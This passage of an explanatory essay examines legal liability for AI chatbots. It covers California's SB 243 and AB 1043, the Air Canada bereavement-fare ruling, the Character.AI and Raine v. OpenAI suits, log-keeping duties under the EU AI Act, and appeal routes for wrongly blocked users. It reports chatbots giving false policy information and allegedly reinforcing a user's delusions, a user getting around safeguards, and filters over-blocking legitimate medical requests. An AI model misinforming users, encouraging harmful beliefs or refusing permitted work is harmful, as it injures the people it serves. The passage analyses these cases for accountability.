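The operator must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, including referring users at risk to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law excludes bots used only for customer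 service, so it would not normally cover an airline's ticket assistant.

The state's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, relies on the operating system to identify minors for the operator. As enacted in 2025, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up a phone or computer for a child, the operating system must ask for the child's age or date of birth. It then sends apps one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A developer must request the age group when a user downloads and opens the app.

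The two laws fit together because AB 1043 treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age group. If a companion app receives the signal for a 14-year-old, its developer can't claim under SB 243 not to have known that the user was a minor. The operating system supplies the age group, and the developer decides how the app uses it. The phone doesn't have to read any conversations, and the app receives only an age group, which reveals much less than a copy of a passport.

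The signal's accuracy depends on the person who set up the device, because AB 1043 doesn't require anyone to check the age they enter. A child may also use a parent's laptop. The law fits chatbot websites poorly, because a child can open one in a browser without downloading an app. An operating-system company that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for a wrong signal. But if a developer has clear and convincing evidence that the age is wrong, it must use that evidence instead. For example, a tutoring company that knows a pupil is in fifth grade should not treat her as an adult, even if her father's tablet sends an adult age signal.

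Only California's attorney general can enforce AB 1043, while SB 243 lets the family of an injured child sue. AB 1043's penalties per affected child are up to $2,500 for negligent violations and up to $7,500 for intentional ones.

### Who has paid

The clearest ruling against a deployer came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death, and it replied that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal.

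Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, which it said treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt didn't have to show who had built the chatbot or which check had failed. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but another business in the same position would find its reasoning hard to argue against.

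The suits against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, concerned much greater harm. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it, in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product and claims against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

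Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and families in several other states on undisclosed terms. The agreement meant no jury would decide whether better guardrails could have prevented the deaths, or how much responsibility a technology supplier bears for another company's app.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, concerns a guardrail more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to the complaint, nobody ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If that is right, the classifier worked, and the failure was in how OpenAI had set up the response to flagged messages.

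OpenAI denied responsibility when it answered the complaint in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. This defence puts some of the blame on the person the guardrail was meant to protect. That may be reasonable when the user is a criminal who jailbreaks a model, but it is much harder to defend when the user is a child in danger. That month, other plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

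Character.AI and OpenAI each ran both the model and the application, so the plaintiffs didn't have to work out which of two companies should have intervened. If a start-up's companion app ran on a rented model, the start-up could blame the provider's filter, and the provider could reply that it could not have known the user was a child. Their contract might settle who pays in the end, but it would not stop the child's family from suing both.

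### What the logs show, and to whom

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. People without such a record depend on logs held by the organisation they are complaining about.

| Placement | What the log can contain | Who can usually inspect it | Where a blocked user can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The employer's record of warnings and blocks; a personal filter may keep none | The employer's administrators | The employer's IT help desk |
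| Application | The prompt, the user's identity, the files added and the result of each check | The application's operator | The operator's support staff |
| Gateway | Prompts and results from every connected application | The organisation's security staff, and sometimes the vendor | The IT help desk, if the user can tell that the gateway was responsible |
| Provider | Requests, classifier results and account history, for as long as the contract allows | The provider; the customer under some arrangements | The provider on its own apps; otherwise usually the operator |

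The application's log is often the best one for explaining a decision, because it can show what the model received and who was asking. But it can't show why a provider's classifier stopped a reply unless the provider returns a reason.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require some of these records. Deployers will have to keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, but the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* limits this to logs "under their control". An employer that rents a CV-sorting tool may control very few. The tool's provider has a matching duty for the logs it controls, so the two need to agree who keeps what. The duty covers logs that the high-risk system generates, which may not include those of a separate gateway.

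Zero data retention makes this harder. If the model provider deletes each prompt and the hospital's application records only errors, nobody can later reconstruct a dangerous answer. A hospital that chooses such a contract to protect patients' privacy has to keep its own record if it wants to investigate mistakes.

Regulators can demand evidence, but which regulator is responsible depends on who built the system. Under the European Union's amendments, the AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company, or group of companies, made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, as with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems, so they would normally supervise a hospital tool that a local company built on an OpenAI model. If that tool fails, the national authority may have to examine the application while the AI Office examines the model.

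Victims who were not part of the conversation have the weakest access to its records. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. According to the complaint, OpenAI had declined to provide the full conversations. Providers have good reasons not to give private chats to anyone who asks, but a family may then have to sue before it knows whether it has a case. When only the customer receives a misuse alert, as with Anthropic's new monitoring system, the provider may not have the evidence either.

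### Where a wrongly blocked user can complain

People who are refused an answer have fewer legal protections than people harmed by a bad one. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles users of online platforms to reasons and an appeal when a platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts. It is much less clear that these rights cover a chatbot's refusal to write something. Gorwa and Veale note that lawmakers designed the Act for content that users upload, not for AI tools. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator about a suspected violation, but refusing to answer a harmless question usually doesn't violate the Act.

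The new EU ban gives companies a reason to block too much. A company that lets through abusive images risks a fine in the millions, while one that refuses a surgeon's request for a picture of a breast reconstruction risks only losing a customer. The ban doesn't cover legitimate medical uses, but the law gives the surgeon no new way to make the company's filter accept such requests.

Even a company willing to correct its mistakes needs to know which guardrail caused them. Protect the Stack notes that internet users have to satisfy the terms of every service between speaker and audience, including some they have never heard of. Similarly, if the hospital's tool shows only "request blocked", the pharmacist can't tell whose rule blocked her. Her help desk can correct the hospital's own rule in minutes, but it can't change the provider's classifier. Anthropic already gives developers a code that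 identifies which of its classifiers stopped a request. If the application recorded that code and showed her a reference number, the help desk would at least know where to send the complaint.

The speed of a review also matters. A novelist complaining about a blocked violent scene may be able to wait a week, but the pharmacist with a poisoned patient needs an answer at once. The hospital can let her override its own filter, then review the decision afterwards. It can't let her override a block on the provider's servers unless the provider has agreed in advance, so she also needs a poisons manual or a telephone line that doesn't depend on the model.
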